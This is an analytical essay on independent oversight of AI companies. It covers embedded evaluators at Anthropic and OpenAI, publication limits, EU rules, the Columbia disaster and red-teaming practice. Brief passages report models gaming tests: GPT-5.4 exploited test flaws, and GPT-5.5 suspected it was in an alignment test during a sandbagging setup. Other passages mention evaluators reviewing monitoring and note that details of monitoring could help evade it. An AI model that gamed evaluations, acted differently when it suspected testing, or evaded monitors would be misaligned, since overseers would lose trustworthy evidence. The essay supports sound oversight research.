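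Access to a model's written reasoning can change how evaluators interpret a test result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose. The model understood that a high score might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge, but it still answered correctly. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been reassured. Apollo had less reason to be, because it also read the reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of these samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control version.

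In a similar case, METR's first evaluation results suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and METR discounted those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

Embedded evaluators can also look at how a company makes decisions. Anthropic says these evaluators can watch a model during training, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

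### Six people inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that this access was broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

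METR may also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That right discourages Anthropic from abusing redactions. If Anthropic cut an embarrassing result and called it a trade secret, METR could tell readers that it considered the cut unjustified.

METR is the only evaluator at the top of Anthropic's three levels. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. At the lowest level, reviewers such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio examine narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader who sees only "independently evaluated" can't tell which level applied.

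Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in comments published by Global Security Mag that ["Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab"](#).

He expects that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with the internal documents, so some things will go unreviewed. He adds that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the same arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

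Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but how much this matters depends on what they are looking for. Suppose a company has 1,000 safety records and 50 of them contain a fault. An evaluator who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only one record contains a fault, her chance is 6%. A small team can therefore discover that a company is generally careless, but it will probably miss a single grave mistake unless it gets a lead, perhaps from an employee who can speak freely. These odds apply only if the evaluator picks the records. If the company picks them, 60 clean records may be very weak evidence that the rest are clean.

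### Terms at OpenAI

OpenAI tried a more restricted arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, each sent one researcher. The two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they used its devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

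In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what assessors may receive according to their task, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. They differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

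| Arrangement | Size or length | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | No prior approval; METR can describe and dispute redactions |
| Summer pilot at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Some technical staff | A broad summary; redactions could stay secret |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
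| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. These claims are useful to test, but an assessor with an agreed list has less chance to discover that the list omits something. The reviewers of the coding agent discovered such an omission when they drew the system themselves. thezvi notes that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

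Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule guards against publishing rumours, but an employee's memory of a meeting may be the only evidence of why managers ignored a warning.

The main dispute was over interviews. Employees who are not on the approved list may contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and no assessor can read the company's internal chat. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, accused the company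 of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. thezvi reports that the stated reasons for the dismissals involved sharing information during an outside collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

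OpenAI also influences appointments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but Apollo's announcement confirms that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview. Of the four, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is the least like an outside auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

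### Why companies set limits

The companies have real reasons for caution. They worry that evaluators could take valuable secrets to a competitor, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. To prevent this, they have discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A detailed published account of how a company monitors its agents could also help an attacker, or a future model trained on it, avoid the monitoring.

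UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property protection. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

That promise is hard to check, because a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A rival would want to know how much computing power Anthropic uses to train its models, and METR needed such figures to work out why the models were improving faster. When only the company and the evaluator have seen a passage, the public can't judge whether the company had a good reason to remove it. A government body with the right security clearance could read the full text and say whether the cuts were fair, without publishing the secrets.

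The limits can also undermine other safeguards. An employee may say less when a colleague is sitting beside the evaluator. And limits on moving between companies rule out assigning evaluators at random from a common list, as the researchers did in Gujarat, unless each assignment is long and followed by a waiting period.

Control over publication changed within days that autumn. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although both had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence in September. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions. It kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides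 established a working relationship.

### Dependence without a fee

Even an evaluator who takes no money can become dependent on a developer for access. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the investigators from METR and Redwood at first had two days at OpenAI and eventually got six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They said that they stood by their findings and that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

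This is unusually direct evidence of the pressure because it comes from the people who felt it, though it doesn't show that they softened any particular finding. A reviewer who expects to need the company's permission again may choose milder words without intending to mislead anyone, and disclosing fees wouldn't reveal this. More than 200 researchers have signed the evaluators' open letter, which also asks for protection from retaliation, independent control of findings and broad access.

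Anthropic drew a comparison with bank examiners when it announced METR's access. The comparison is weakest on independence, because a bank can't refuse further visits from its examiner. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided because no uniform rules govern it.

Over time, challengers who depend on a company also become familiar with it, which may be why the factory auditors reported slightly fewer violations when they returned. To limit this without losing what the team has learned, a company could replace a third of the embedded team every few months and send the team's evidence to a visiting reviewer who has never worked there. The reviewer could draw on the team's knowledge without worrying about disappointing colleagues.

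### What the law requires

A legal duty could give evaluators access that doesn't depend on an invitation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but Reuters notes that the accord does not specify how the reviews should be done. A month later, researchers from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an institution that would set safety standards for the industry and keep a register of serious incidents, according to TVN24. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering errors.

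The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public safety. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

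The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test its models for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

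The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, though it gives a company little reason to help new ones get started. The company still chooses the evaluators and can pay them. The Code's requirement also covers only tests of the model, so a company could meet it without letting any outsider criticise the argument that connects the test results to its decision.

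## What makes an organisation act on a challenge?

Even when an evaluator with full access and no conflict of interest finds a fault, the company may not fix it. Finding a risk and acting on it are separate steps, and different people often have to take them. In January 2003, NASA engineers got most of the way to identifying a risk but could not get their managers to act on it.

### Three requests for a picture

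About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day. Engineers needed a picture of the wing in orbit to judge the damage. The US military might be able to take one, and three people asked for it.

| Date | Who asked | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | The head of the film analysts, in person | A shuttle manager asked the military on 22 January to start planning |
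| 21 January | A contractor's manager, by phone | Another shuttle manager asked the military what it would take |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, who co-led the engineers assessing the damage, by email to his own department | Shuttle managers saw it as an engineer's wish, not an operational need |

On 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard about the enquiries. She asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they knew of none, but she did not ask the engineers assessing the damage. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham believed that nobody could repair the damage anyway, and she worried about interrupting the crew's experiments. Nobody in charge of the mission had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures were.

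The engineers then heard that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". They couldn't show one, because they needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. The board that investigated the accident concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers had to prove the shuttle unsafe. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads.

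The engineers' doubts also got less attention as they were passed up to senior managers. On 24 January, the engineers briefed a manager for 40 minutes, and he gave Ham's team a three-minute summary. The engineers had headed one slide with a reassuring phrase about the "conservatism" of their test data, but noted at the bottom that the foam was 640 times larger than the pieces used in the tests. The official minutes of Ham's meeting did not mention the foam.

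The engineers' own analysis concluded that the damage did not threaten the flight, and Rocha accepted this. But the engineers knew how uncertain the analysis was, and their managers accepted the conclusion without taking the uncertainty into account. The day before she stopped the enquiries, Ham wrote to her boss that the safety argument for flying after an earlier loss of foam had been "lousy", but she did nothing about the flight in progress. Managers were under pressure to launch a part of the space station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date.

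On 1 February, hot gas entered Columbia's damaged wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven. Before the board finished its work, the journalist Furniss reported that no one knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle might have been possible, though very difficult.

The shuttle programme's managers controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and waivers of those requirements. Safety staff depended largely on the same programme for their funding. When NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request for pictures, he left the matter to shuttle managers. The board therefore recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would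 verify that a shuttle was ready for launch and oversee requests for waivers.

### What red-teamers in China described

Columbia is a single, extreme case. Ren and colleagues studied more ordinary work, interviewing 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did. The interviewees included company testers, contractors, engineers, university researchers and a product manager. The systems they worked on had uses ranging from online shopping to psychological therapy.

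Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said it started after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, fixing a serious fault that might have taken an afternoon at the design stage means redoing work the company has already paid for and perhaps missing a launch date.

Some managers resisted what the testers found. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending engineers win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team examined a weather-prediction system and found a weakness in its basic design that the defenders could not repair. Leaders angrily ordered the team to stop.

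Other companies fixed only what a regulator might punish, which Ren and colleagues call "organizational mediocracy". An expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at a shopping platform said her company would settle for being second worst in its industry on safety, since regulators would then look elsewhere.

The researchers use "inertia" to describe settings where testers find little because nobody encourages them to look hard. One participant said that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model looked for faults where the training suggested, and became less creative. Another participant's manager told the team to skip methods already published online, saying the engineers would have dealt with them. The team was therefore unlikely to notice if the engineers had missed any.

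Many red-teamers also had low status. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who had to look at disturbing material. At one company, men who found AI-generated pornography distressing left or moved to other work, and managers gave the task to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. An intern can report a fault but is badly placed to insist that a senior engineer fix it, because she lacks the influence that bank regulators consider part of effective challenge.

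These interviews are good evidence that such obstacles exist, and they show how a manager can weaken a test without openly forbidding it, but they can't show how common this is. The researchers recruited through social networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people may have referred friends who shared their complaints. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience, and some may not have known why a manager refused to act. The managers might have described the same events differently. Some counts cover only 15 of the 17 participants. China's rules on online content may explain the lists of forbidden terms, and testing a shopping app is different work from judging the risk of a catastrophe.

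### Whether people speak up

Members of Rocha's team told investigators that they had feared ridicule if they pressed their concerns. Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, calls the opposite condition psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without humiliation or punishment.

In a study published in 1996, Edmondson expected to find fewer medication errors in hospital units with better leadership. Across eight units, the better-led ones had more recorded errors. A colleague who didn't know the figures interviewed staff, and his findings suggested that nurses in the more open units were more willing to report mistakes. The sample was very small, but the result is a useful warning to AI companies that a rise in concerns from staff may mean either that the company has become more dangerous or that staff are less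 afraid to speak up.

Amy Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that psychologically safe teams did more to learn, for example by discussing errors, and that this learning was associated with better performance. In 2017, Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was associated with more information sharing, more learning and better performance. An earlier meta-analysis by Bret Sanner and Stuart Bunderson found stronger links in work that depends heavily on knowledge, as safety review does. Most of this research uses surveys, which can't easily show whether psychological safety improves performance or teams feel safe because they are doing well.

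Psychological safety also can't make anyone act on what people say. At NASA, three people asked for pictures, and OpenAI's testers voiced doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o. On 23 January, a colleague offered to pursue pictures for Rocha through official channels. Rocha declined because managers had already decided against them, and he thought only firm data would change their minds. He seems to have held back more because he expected the request to fail than because he was afraid, and a friendlier atmosphere would not have changed that expectation.

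### Who has to answer at AI companies

The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI give reviewers an advisory role and leave the decision to executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The board can reverse that decision.

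The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group. The index also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The index relied on public documents and companies' survey answers, which describe formal powers well but are a poor guide to how executives use them. For example, a chief executive may listen to his advisers more than the rules require.

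Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a policy that lets a single reviewer stop a launch, though a reviewer can try to persuade someone who has that power. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Under Anthropic's rules, the two decision-makers see colleagues' comments as well as the draft, so some disagreement reaches them. But when a committee sends up a single recommendation, an executive may not learn that three of its seven members opposed it. A company can prevent this with little effort by attaching each signed objection to the recommendation and requiring the executive to answer in writing before the launch.

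Even a written objection may have no effect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August risk report, thezvi (2026) complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also says, based on his reading of the report, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of it by the time he wrote. METR later provided outside scrutiny of the part about the pace of AI research. The trust may have had good reasons not to request a review, but without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it decided against one or never considered it.

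Executives can also change the rules that reviewers apply. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. thezvi expects that if a model crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects the company to act cautiously if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below a threshold. If he is right, a reviewer who proves that a model has crossed a threshold would still have to persuade the company that the threshold is sensible.

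### What a challenge costs

Most objections to a launch will be false alarms if dangerous launches are rare. Suppose two of a company's next 100 launches would cause serious harm, and its reviewers object to 90% of the dangerous launches and 10% of the safe ones. They will raise 1.8 correct objections on average (2 × 0.9) and 9.8 mistaken ones (98 × 0.1), so about five in six objections will be wrong even though the reviewers are good at their job.

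If every objection delays a launch by two weeks, the company loses nearly 20 weeks to false alarms over the 100 launches. The delays are justified if preventing one harmful launch is worth more than about 5.4 needless delays (9.8 ÷ 1.8). Preventing a possible catastrophe easily meets that standard, but preventing a slightly annoying tone of voice may not. Delay can also be dangerous, for example when the new model has better safeguards than the one it replaces.

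An executive who has seen five mistaken objections may dismiss the sixth. Minor comments can also distract her from serious ones. If reviewers send her 40 comments on a risk report and 37 concern wording, she may spend her time on those 37. Grading criticisms by severity, as METR does, helps if reviewers don't inflate the grades to get attention.

Ritual review can also do less visible harm by making people more confident without making anything safer. Ren and colleagues cite research on organisations suggesting that when it is hard to tell whether a practice works, procedures tend to become more complicated and draw resources away from the original purpose. NASA held elaborate reviews before each launch, and one of them had accepted the argument that Ham called lousy. That approval made it harder to object during Columbia's flight, because engineers who called the foam dangerous would have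 been contradicting the programme's most rigorous review, in which many of them had taken part.

A company can look for signs that its reviews have become a ritual by counting how many changed a claim, a safeguard or a date. If each review had a 10% chance of changing something, 20 in a row would change nothing only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A long run without changes could still mean that the developers' work was excellent, so the company should also plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

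### Who should have the last word?

One argument for leaving the decision with managers is that they have to consider both a model's uses and how it might fail, and they answer for the result. People would blame a reviewer with a veto for a disaster she allowed, but they would rarely notice a useful product she had delayed, so she has a reason to refuse too often. Managers may also think less carefully about a risk if they regard it as the reviewer's responsibility. And a veto is of little use to a reviewer whose career depends on the people she would have to stop.

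Managers have the opposite bias. They gain from a launch, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Dismissing an executive afterwards would not undo that harm. Managers also tend to hear about a problem last and in summary, as Ham did. These are good reasons for a veto when the possible harm is extreme and irreversible, especially if whoever holds it doesn't depend on the company for pay or promotion.

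In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally recorded that they opposed the launch, because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. In 2003, the same head of safety had let shuttle managers decide whether to seek pictures of possible foam damage to Columbia. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled both officials. He accepted some risk to the shuttle but argued that if foam damaged it, the crew could shelter in the space station. The two officials accepted that point and did not appeal. The shuttle returned safely, though one safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin judged the odds correctly. The process was still much better than in 2003, because Griffin heard the objections from the people who held them, explained publicly why he was going ahead, and had a plan in case they were right.

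Reviewers might prevent many failures with powers smaller than a veto. Columbia's engineers only wanted a photograph, and a right to demand evidence would have been enough to get NASA to ask for one. An AI company could let its reviewers require a specific test, or hold a launch for up to two weeks while someone runs it. It could also follow the Columbia board's advice on waivers and let only people with no responsibility for the launch date relax a safety threshold. Executives would still decide whether to release a model, but they could no longer refuse to look for the evidence or change the standard by themselves.
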